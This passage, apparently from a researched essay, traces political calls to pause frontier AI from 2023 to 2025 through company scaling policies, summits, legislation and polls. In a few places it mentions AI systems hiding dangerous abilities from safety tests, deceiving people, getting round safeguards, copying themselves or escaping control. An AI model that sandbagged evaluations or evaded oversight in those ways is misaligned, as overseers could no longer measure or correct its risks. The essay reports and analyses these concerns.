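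Stewart spoke to a local newspaper before the London event in Parliament Square. In *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023), he raised worries about job losses, disinformation and governments using AI for surveillance before turning to extinction. He was slightly more optimistic about politicians than he had been and thought the British government was taking the subject seriously compared with others, but he saw the protesters' job as saying that this was still not enough.

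The protests attracted far more press coverage than their size would suggest, according to *Go Mobilize*, an essay that compared them with earlier campaigns against genetically modified crops. But few policymakers saw AI as an existential risk, and it was unclear whether any of those who did supported a pause. Sunak could agree with Hinton about the danger without supporting the pause that the protesters outside DeepMind wanted.

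### Anthropic's conditional pause

On 19 September 2023, three days before the letter's six months ran out, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities got ahead of its precautions. It based the policy on a framework from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities.

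Anthropic's policy covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These are far short of extinction, so the policy should in principle stop a model well before it could kill everyone. The company sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), which resembled the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level combined a capability threshold with the safeguards required for models above it.

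| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as unreliable information about biological weapons | Security against opportunistic attackers; standard precautions before release |
| ASL-3 | Substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat and states could defeat only at significant expense; release only after expert testers fail to get dangerous help from it |
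| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic classified its model Claude 2 as ASL-2 and thought other companies' best models were probably ASL-2 too. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic had to detect an ASL-3 model before finishing it. It would run tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computation, which avoids one problem with a fixed compute threshold. Anthropic wanted the tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. A model just short of the warning level at one test could grow only fourfold before the next, so the warning should come before the model became dangerous.

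If a test gave a warning and the ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue training. Otherwise, it would stop training and investigate. If it decided that the test had been too sensitive, it would design a new one, update the policy and resume. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay on hold until the security was in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

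Anthropic would have to stop training a model only if it lacked the necessary security. If it had the security but not the other precautions it needed, it could finish training the model but would have to delay its release. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

This was a much easier promise for developers to make than the one the letter had requested. Anthropic's policy did not require a pause in 2023, because it allowed the company to train models more powerful than GPT-4 until its tests found something dangerous.

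### Who decides when to stop

Under this policy, Anthropic itself ran the tests and decided whether a warning was a false alarm. The people making that decision would work for a company that lost money whenever training stopped. Anthropic could also change the rules with the approval of its board after consulting a body of trustees. It promised to publish test results where possible, but no outsider could order it to stop.

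Campaigners had already objected to arrangements of this kind. The March letter had asked for outside checks. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said the safety pledges that the White House obtained from AI companies in July were "not nearly up to the task", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. He was not talking about Anthropic's policy, but the company wrote that its precautions for existing models overlapped substantially with those pledges.

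Anthropic defended the policy by comparing it to the way car and aircraft makers test products before selling them. A company that wanted to train a bigger model would first have to solve the safety problems in its way, so commercial pressure would encourage safety research. Researchers could also use the best existing models for that work, which partly answers Nora Belrose's worry that a pause would leave them with only weak models to study.

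Tying the pause to evidence also makes it easier for sceptics to accept. LeCun did not expect dangerous abilities for decades, so he would have lost little by agreeing to stop if they appeared, whereas the letter called for a pause before anyone had shown him the danger.

The defence depends on the tests being reliable. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned ASL-4 model might be aware enough to hide its abilities from some of them. If that happened, the tests would not produce the evidence meant to trigger a pause, and the most dangerous models would be the least likely to have their training paused.

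The promise also bound only Anthropic, which hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies and create a "race to the top". Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in 2026. Even in the first version, it said that it might substantially loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. A company that expects its rivals to be reckless could be tempted to see such an emergency too early.

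The British government liked the general idea and encouraged companies to adopt such policies before its summit. Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's own policy. By the autumn of 2023, a government was supporting a kind of pause that might never happen, and none of the leading companies had adopted the pause the letter called for.

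### The letter's organisers after six months

The six-month pause requested by the Future of Life Institute would have ended on 22 September. Gizmodo's *Everything That's Happened in AI Since Open Letter* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a firing gun, since companies had only sped up. The institute used the date to call for regulation. It pointed out that since March the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and the White House had called emergency meetings.

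Aguirre told Axios that he was "pretty hopeful" about the coming British summit, which he saw as the best chance of "slowing down" AI development. Axios noted that this was a subtle change from his original goal. Aguirre thought it essential for China to take a leading part, and he saw its approval process for chatbots as proof that governments could slow the release of AI if they wanted to. The example supports his point about releasing products, but the letter had been about training.

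Max Tegmark, the institute's president, still wanted to stop developers from making models more powerful until the models met agreed safety standards. But he now said that "agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause," The Decoder reported. This reversed the order in the letter, since governments would agree on the rules first and companies would then stop because their models could not meet them.

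This was easier to ask of a government, since standards sound like ordinary regulation and nobody has to vote for a halt. But whether development paused would then depend entirely on how strict the standards were. Developers might have had to stop for years if they had to prove that a model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, as the letter had proposed, while a standard that existing models could meet would have stopped nobody. Days before the summit, Tegmark called for standards that would turn a "race to the bottom" into a "race to the top", according to Slashdot's *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'*. Anthropic had used the same phrase for its own policy, though it expected companies to start the race voluntarily.

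Tegmark considered the letter a success because it had made concern about AI mainstream. Reid Hoffman had co-founded Inflection, an AI company that would have had to obey any pause. He thought the letter had damaged the organisers' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade, and he accused the organisers of "virtue signaling" and of claiming that only they cared about humanity. Both men could be right, since the public and AI developers are different audiences.

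### The Bletchley Park summit

Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration. The United States and China were both among them, as Aguirre had hoped.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) accepts much of the campaigners' description of the problem. It says that nobody fully understands what the most advanced models can do, and that people might misuse them or have trouble controlling them, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Its strongest passage warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Six months earlier, mainly researchers and activists had argued that a model could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it.

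The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration. It uses "catastrophic", which covers extinction but also much smaller disasters, such as those in Anthropic's policy, so a government could agree without accepting that AI might kill everyone. The governments did not mention a pause, set a compute threshold or adopt binding rules. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing the dangers, and said that companies building the most powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They agreed to study the risks together, but each country would develop its own policies, which might differ. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and planned to meet again in 2024.

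China's agreement gave some support to the view that rival powers could at least discuss the danger. It was weak evidence that they could agree to a pause, because nothing in the declaration would have made either country fall behind in AI development. The governments supported safety tests and ways of measuring risk, but they did not agree on a standard that a model had to meet or on what would happen if it failed, and Tegmark's new plan depended on both.

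In May, PauseAI had asked for a summit. When one was held, behind high metal fences, the group's members protested outside in the rain. Rowley (2023) reported in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* that their placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, said he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to adulthood and doubted that the summit would be enough to protect her. Sunak, who had done more than most leaders to put the danger on the agenda, warned that it was "important not to be alarmist". Meindertsma considered the declaration a small first step and wanted binding treaties like the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and the international ban on blinding laser weapons.

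## How the calls lost political attention, 2024 to early 2025

Political attention to the calls fell unevenly between the Bletchley summit and the third summit in the series, fifteen months later, where the American vice-president said he had not come to talk about safety. No government had ever adopted the demand for a pause, and it almost disappeared from official politics. Extinction came up less often and in vaguer terms, though some politicians and journalists kept raising it. Safety regulation grew through most of 2024, and its sharpest reversal came in Washington in January 2025.

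### What the counts show

No good count of news articles, internet searches or parliamentary speeches about extinction risk or a pause covers the whole period. Researchers have measured the rise in attention fairly well, but they have hardly measured the decline.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most careful study of the rise in AI coverage. It examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Coverage of AI rose tenfold, while danger framing rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, so the number of alarming stories grew mainly because there were more stories about AI. The tenfold figure may be too high, because the articles were found through Google Search, which seems to favour recent pages. The study also defined danger much more broadly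 than extinction, and its data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement.

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the newspaper database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with a clear increase from around 2017. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* describes a similar peak in 2023, when for the first time more newspaper articles about the apocalypse touched on AI than on nuclear weapons.

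Even then, extinction was a minor theme in coverage of AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which sorted Swedish articles by the kind of risk they discussed, found that short-term risks gained much more space after ChatGPT's release than long-term ones, and that most articles made no argument about risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential threats made up 6.7 per cent of the coverage of AI's harms in North America and 9 per cent in Europe. The calls therefore had less attention to lose than the headlines of May 2023 suggest.

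*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers articles from six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, which includes part of the period of decline. The study began with 921,057 links and ended with 31,252 readable articles, partly because many pages were paywalled or dead. GPT-4o then identified the articles that described AI's effects. Economic and environmental harms were the most common risks overall, while right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use. The study compares coverage by country and political leaning, not over time, so it doesn't show when coverage peaked.

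By the end of 2023, Google searches for AI's existential risk had fallen back towards their earlier level, which suggests that public curiosity faded before politicians lost interest. But searches for the broader terms "AI risk" and "AI safety" were growing steadily in 2025, with an unexplained jump between 5 June and 1 August, according to *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*. These would also include searches by people who weren't worried about extinction, such as company lawyers looking up compliance rules.

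People who declared the alarm over relied mostly on impressions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who had long criticised what she called AI panic, wrote in Techdirt's *2024* that it "reached a peak and then fell down", but offered no numbers. One of her first commenters thought it was higher than ever. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, a brief based on a TechCrunch article, likewise describes how the industry's more profitable vision drowned out the warnings. These impressions, including the commenter's, may have depended on what each writer happened to read.

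There is even less evidence about legislatures. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the industry coalition Chamber of Progress, covers 28 congressional hearings held in 2023. The coalition found that members of Congress began the year discussing a new federal agency for AI and ended it discussing separate rules for different uses. It had an interest in that result, and it did not count mentions of extinction. Still, if the finding is right, by the end of 2023 Congress was already moving away from the licensing agency that Sam Altman had asked for in May.

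The only count of how many members of Congress take artificial general intelligence seriously was made after political attention had passed its low point. *What Washington says about AGI* used one AI model to search for every member's statements on AI and another to score them. Roughly 20 of the 535 members appeared to take it seriously. A single count can't show a trend, and the author admits that such scoring is subjective. The written agreements of governments and companies are a better guide, since their texts can be compared.

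### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors' duty to humanity came before any duty to investors. The directors gave almost no explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four of them had voted for the dismissal, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a leader of its work on controlling superintelligence, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had links to effective altruism.

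More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in Altman's removal. Within five days Altman was back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats.

There is little evidence that this was a defeat for those who wanted AI to go slower, although many people took it as one. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had argued in September that AI development should slow to a tenth or a fifth of its current speed, so he would have had good reason to say if the dispute had been about pace. Toner later said the main reason was that Altman had withheld information from the board.

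The crisis also suggested that a board would struggle to impose a pause. OpenAI's board had more legal freedom to ignore profit than almost any other board in the industry, yet it failed to replace its chief executive. A board that ordered the company to stop training its next model would have faced the same employees and investors. Anthropic's conditional pause faced the same problem.

Journalists still took extinction risk seriously that winter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) opened in February by saying that companies were spending vast sums on a technology that its creators admitted might wipe out humanity. It added that most people dismissed this as "too ludicrous to be true".

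### The Senate roadmap and Cowen's column

Sutskever left OpenAI on 14 May 2024. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) described him as the company's last influential leader known to question Altman's push to release AI quickly, and said that all of Altman's competitors had by then embraced the same approach.

The next day a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, published a roadmap for AI legislation. They had spent months in closed briefings with executives, researchers and campaigners, and one briefing had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. The senators mainly asked for at least $32 billion a year in public money for civilian AI research. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) found that the roadmap and its supporting material mentioned existential risk just once, in a note that some participants in a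 briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic.

The senators were more interested than a count of one phrase suggests. They also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and judge how dangerous it would be. But they set no deadline and left the committees to legislate in the usual way, so in practice the committees did not have to act.

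Other members of Congress had firmer plans. In April Mitt Romney and three other senators had proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed in 2023 that developers of advanced models should need a licence. Ted Lieu, a congressman who had signed the extinction statement, and his colleague Sara Jacobs added a clause to a defence bill requiring a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Congress fast-tracked none of the plans for supervising frontier models, and Romney expected nothing that year "because we move as slow as molasses". None of these legislators was asking for a pause. They had moved from extinction in general to specific ways AI might help kill large numbers of people, which are easier to write into a bill.

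The economist Tyler Cowen took the roadmap as evidence that "AI safetyism" had probably peaked as an intellectual movement with the pause letter in March 2023. His Bloomberg column, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?*, noted that Schumer's group wanted to fund AI and keep America ahead, and that the companies had all released better models in spring 2024. He thought lawmakers would rather live with the risks of American systems than face Chinese ones without an American counterweight. He still expected safety work to continue "under many guises".

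Cowen was right about the pause, but March 2023 is too early a date for the whole movement's peak. The extinction statement, the Biden administration's order on AI and the Bletchley summit all came later, and each got further with governments than the letter had. The new model releases he cited are weak evidence of declining political attention, because companies had released better models throughout 2023, including in the months when politicians were most worried. He also named the hundreds of bills then before American state legislatures as one of the biggest obstacles to AI development. That is hard to reconcile with the movement being dead, even if most of the bills dealt with narrower problems than extinction.

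People who still wanted rules for frontier models replied that lawmakers' lack of interest was itself dangerous. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told policymakers that waiting for concrete harm would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Roll Call reported in June that a handful of lawmakers planned to keep pressing the issue, so it was not dead, though Cowen would have predicted such limited support.

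### Seoul

The second AI summit was held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May, the week after the roadmap. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about their industry, treats it as an early sign of the coming change because the hosts added innovation to the agenda. Adding it was a small change, since governments at Bletchley had already endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation. The governments at Seoul were more specific than before about the gravest dangers. Their ministers' statement named models that might deceive people, get round safeguards or copy themselves without permission. However, China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign this statement.

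Sixteen companies also made safety commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Musk's xAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement. Each promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model "at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set.

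This was a conditional pause, and it now covered most of the leading developers. More companies than ever had signed up to the safety movement's most cautious proposal for stopping, in the same week that commentators were declaring the movement finished. The companies gave up little by signing. As under Anthropic's policy, each company judged itself, and nobody could penalise it for breaking its word. Several failed to publish a framework by the agreed deadline, the next summit. The unconditional pause proposed in 2023 was not on the agenda.

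### California's SB 1047

The most serious attempt of 2024 to turn such promises into law was SB 1047, a California bill. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February with the backing of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. That much compute was several times the usual estimates for GPT-4, and probably more than anyone had yet used. Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon the model had helped to create, or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 an outside auditor would check whether the developer was following its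 plan. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

The bill would not have paused AI development. Developers would have written their own plans and certified that they were following them, without the "pre-approval for advanced systems" that Cowen had described. The state's main power would have been to sue. A company that kept the promises it had made at Seoul would already have been doing much of what the bill required.

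The bill's text also did not mention extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of the idea that AI systems will tend to seek power, describes the bill as "aimed largely" at existential risk. It cites the bill and Bletchley as evidence of unprecedented political concern, which it argues was not yet justified. The description fairly reflects why many supporters wanted the bill, but the harms listed in the bill were closer in scale to those in Anthropic's policy. A legislator who thought extinction absurd could have voted for it out of concern about cyberattacks on hospitals.

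Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by large majorities at the end of August 2024. Bengio, Hinton and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic, after winning amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that left it out could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of where people used a model. His first objection describes a real weakness of compute thresholds, but it is a better reason to add rules for small models than to have none for large ones.

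The veto was a defeat for safety regulation, but Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In the month before the veto, he had signed 17 other AI bills, including one that required large developers to help people detect synthetic content, as the March 2023 letter had requested. A year later, he signed a lighter law, also written by Wiener, that required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

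Weiss-Blatt called SB 1047 a "cautionary tale" and grouped the European Union's AI Act with it. Her account of the Act conflates a change of mood with a change in the law, because European officials were having doubts about regulation when they had more of it than before. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, said that the regulatory bar had perhaps been set too high, and in September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the EU that regulation was holding back young technology firms. But the Act had entered into force in August, with extra duties for the developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Britain's Labour Party had also won an election in July after promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models.

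### Biden's order and the Paris summit

In December 2024, a bipartisan task force in the US House of Representatives advised Congress not to impose undue burdens on developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". This put the burden of proof on those who feared harm, whereas the Future of Life Institute had asked in its letter for developers to bear it.

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day, as the Republican platform had promised. Biden had signed the order in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. It required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. On 23 January, Trump signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

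The loss of the order mattered less in practice than as a symbol. The order had never limited what anyone could train, and the Commerce Department never completed the permanent reporting rule it proposed in September 2024. But the reporting duty was the only federal requirement aimed specifically at frontier models, and a government cannot enforce a pause without knowing who is training what.

The third summit opened in Paris on 10 February. The French hosts had dropped "safety" from its name and called it the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the event, had dismissed fears about AI's existential dangers as "science fiction". On the second day JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the other leaders that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

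Governments at Bletchley had commissioned a scientific assessment of AI's dangers, led by Bengio. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared at the end of January so that leaders could use it at the Paris summit. It covered loss of human control among many other risks and recorded that experts disagreed widely about how likely this was. The report played little part in the leaders' discussions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response written days before the summit by scholars who cared about safety, criticised the report for treating safety as a property of models rather than of the organisations and societies that use them, and welcomed the French emphasis on AI in the public interest.

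About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain explained that it wanted more in the text about national security and global governance, a position opposite to the one in Vance's speech.

The table compares that statement with the main texts before it.

| Text | What it provides about stopping | Gravest harm it names | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
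| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Voluntary |
| Company commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | No development if a company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | "Severe risks" | Voluntary |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Vetoed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Nothing | Risks to "information integrity" | Voluntary |

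None of the four texts contains the word "extinction". The Bletchley text mentions catastrophe, but the Paris text does not. The signatories in Paris praised the two earlier summits and noted the promises made there, but added nothing to those promises. On the same day, the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

### The renamed institutes

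Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States had followed with one inside its standards agency. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

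The new names reflected the message ministers wanted to send more than the work the staff did. The British institute kept testing frontier models, including for signs that they might escape human control. It dropped its work on bias, which had never been the first priority of those who feared extinction. The American centre remained responsible for testing models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, though with a stronger emphasis on competition with China.

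*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites these bodies to argue the opposite of Cowen's view. It describes how the experts' alarm in 2023 led to a network of government institutes by 2025, and concludes that fear of losing control of AI had gone from the fringe to a "mainstream political and institutional priority" in under three years. The institutes are good evidence that some government interest lasted after the news coverage faded. In 2022 no government employed teams to find out whether a model could deceive its developers, and by 2025 several did. But "priority" overstates the position in 2025, when two of the main sponsors removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names and none of the institutes had the power to stop a training run.

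The low point in Washington was fairly short. In June 2025, the month the American institute was renamed, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported a level of awareness there that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked a witness about superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats. Her colleague Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a bill and said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". That condition would have restricted the release of models but still allowed companies to train them.

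## Why the calls declined

The calls declined in stages, from the drop in Google searches in late 2023 to the US government's turn against safety rules in January 2025. People have blamed six things: stronger models that caused no disaster, the growing losses that stopping would bring, industry money, milder measures that replaced a pause, weak campaigns, and the press's habit of moving on to new stories.

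Anything that caused the decline must have come before it. It should also fit the events of 2026, when company staff and politicians took up the call for a pause. A factor that was just as strong in 2026 as in 2024 might explain why nobody halted development, but it can't fully explain why people stopped asking for a halt. Most of the explanations also assume that the public lost interest, which can be checked against repeated polls.

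### Did the public stop worrying?

YouGov, a polling company, has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Poll | People asked | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
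| YouGov, 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% |
| YouGov, 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| YouGov, 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The smaller polls have margins of error of 3 or 4 points, so the changes from one row to the next mean little. But between April 2023 and December 2024 the share of people who were worried fell by ten points, or more than a fifth, which is about twice the change that chance would easily produce. The rise between March and June 2025 is only just larger than chance would easily produce.

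The wording of the poll probably doesn't explain why concern was so high at the start. YouGov first asked about extinction after a question about a pause that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and people complained on social media that this would frighten respondents. YouGov then ran a second poll that asked about extinction before the pause, listed AI beside eight other threats, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, and the share who were concerned stayed at 46 per cent.

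The trend in general unease about AI is less clear. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charitable funders, found that Americans' worry about AI's effects rose somewhat between 2023 and the summer of 2024, and little further by the spring of 2025. In June 2025, half of the 5,023 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center were more concerned than excited about AI, close to the 52 per cent it had found in August 2023. In YouGov's polls, however, the share expecting AI to affect society badly fell from 42 per cent in March 2024 to 34 per cent that December, then rose to 47 per cent the following June. The fall in worry about extinction may therefore have been part of a brief improvement in AI's reputation, though only YouGov recorded that improvement.

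Support for a pause is harder to track because no later poll in this group repeated the 2023 question. The nearest equivalent is in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), from Verasight, a different polling company.

| Poll | Pause described in the question | People asked | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April 2023 | Six months, with the open letter's warning | 20,810 | 69% | 13% |
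| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Six months, with no arguments | A third of 1,000 | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Six months, with the letter's warning | A third of 1,000 | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Six months, with arguments on both sides | A third of 1,000 | 60% | 20% |
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | Temporary, for AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 1,509 | 67% | 16% |

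Campaigners' own polls gave similar results. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults wanted an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. That wording encourages agreement, since few people will say they want unsafe AI. Support for a ban depends even more on the question. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that 63 per cent of Americans in 2023 favoured banning AI smarter than humans, whereas AI Impacts collected many polls and concluded that most people would support pausing some AI development but not banning AI.

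None of these polls on a pause was taken in 2024, so support could have dipped that year and recovered unnoticed. But about 60% or more of Americans favoured a pause both before and after the political decline. Worry about extinction fell but had largely recovered within five months of the political shift in Washington.

### Why a majority carried so little weight

Hardly anyone votes on AI. According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1 per cent of people call it the most important political issue. In April 2023, when AI was widely covered in the news, it ranked fifth of nine threats to humanity in a YouGov poll, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. People can easily tell a pollster that they are concerned, so 46 per cent concern about AI doesn't mean that 46 per cent of people worry about it seriously. A quarter of Americans were also at least somewhat concerned that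 an alien invasion would end the human race.

On the 2023 figures, about 600 voters in a constituency of 1,000 would support a six-month pause and about 200 would oppose it. Fewer than ten would put AI above every other issue, and some of those would be thinking of jobs or deepfakes rather than extinction. A legislator risks losing only a handful of votes by ignoring the 600, but can expect every large AI company to fight back if they take up the cause. Many voters can support a pause without making it a priority because pollsters ask about one subject at a time, while an election makes voters weigh all of them at once.

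Politicians also had less electoral reason to respond because concern was more common among young Americans, who vote far less reliably than older ones. In April 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 or over.

Many people also hold these opinions loosely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Nate Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk after about an hour and none lowered it. Soares was assessing his own talk, and people who attend such talks are unusual. But opinions that change this easily in an hour can presumably change back over a year of other news. The paper also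 cites a July 2023 poll, paid for by the AI Policy Institute, in which 70 per cent of 1,001 voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. A year later, only about 40 per cent of the Harvard undergraduates in a student survey agreed with it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats polls like these as a sign that governments have growing room to cooperate, but concedes that public concern doesn't necessarily become policy. About as many Americans feared extinction in April 2026 as in April 2023, so new public alarm doesn't explain the early part of the 2026 revival. Politicians could have appealed to a majority all along. The main question is why they, and the journalists who covered them, lost interest and then regained it.

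### Stronger models and no catastrophe

Laboratories went on to train models more powerful than GPT-4, and nothing terrible happened. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on many tests in March 2024, and that September OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems step by step before answering. By then the letter looked to many people like a false alarm.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. Searches had dropped before any model clearly stronger than GPT-4 was on sale, so something else must have caused the first loss of interest. Most of the fall in YouGov's figures came later, between November 2023 and December 2024, which fits better.

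Two years without a disaster were weak evidence against the danger and should have changed few minds. Someone might have thought it equally likely that advanced AI was harmless or that it carried a 10 per cent chance of an obvious disaster within two years. After two years without one, the probability they gave the dangerous view should have fallen from 50 per cent to about 47. It should have fallen a lot only for someone who had expected a catastrophe almost at once. The letter's organisers had not predicted that GPT-4's immediate successor would kill anyone, and Yudkowsky, who expected everyone to die, gave no date.

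The polls offer little support for the idea that familiarity with AI calmed people. In April 2023, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools fairly often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In December 2024, the figure was 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36 per cent among everybody. Young people use AI more and also worry more, which may explain some of the gap, but using a chatbot clearly didn't reassure most users.

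Worry also rose in the first half of 2025, even though models kept improving without a catastrophe, so the absence of disaster can't be enough to keep people calm. It is more plausible that attention drifts when there is no frightening news about AI. This looser version of the explanation fits 2026, when AI agents that had hacked companies were in the headlines.

The best-known specialists who had raised the alarm were still worried after the calls declined, but fewer people were listening to them. In December 2025, as part of a series on correcting AI hype, MIT Technology Review published interviews under the title "The AI doomers feel undeterred". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Helen Toner and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo all remained concerned. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a notice by the interviewer, Garrison Lovely, begins by calling it "a weird time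 to be an AI doomer". OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and talk of a financial bubble was widespread. Lovely picked people known for their concern, so the interviews don't show how many others had quietly changed their minds.

### The price of stopping

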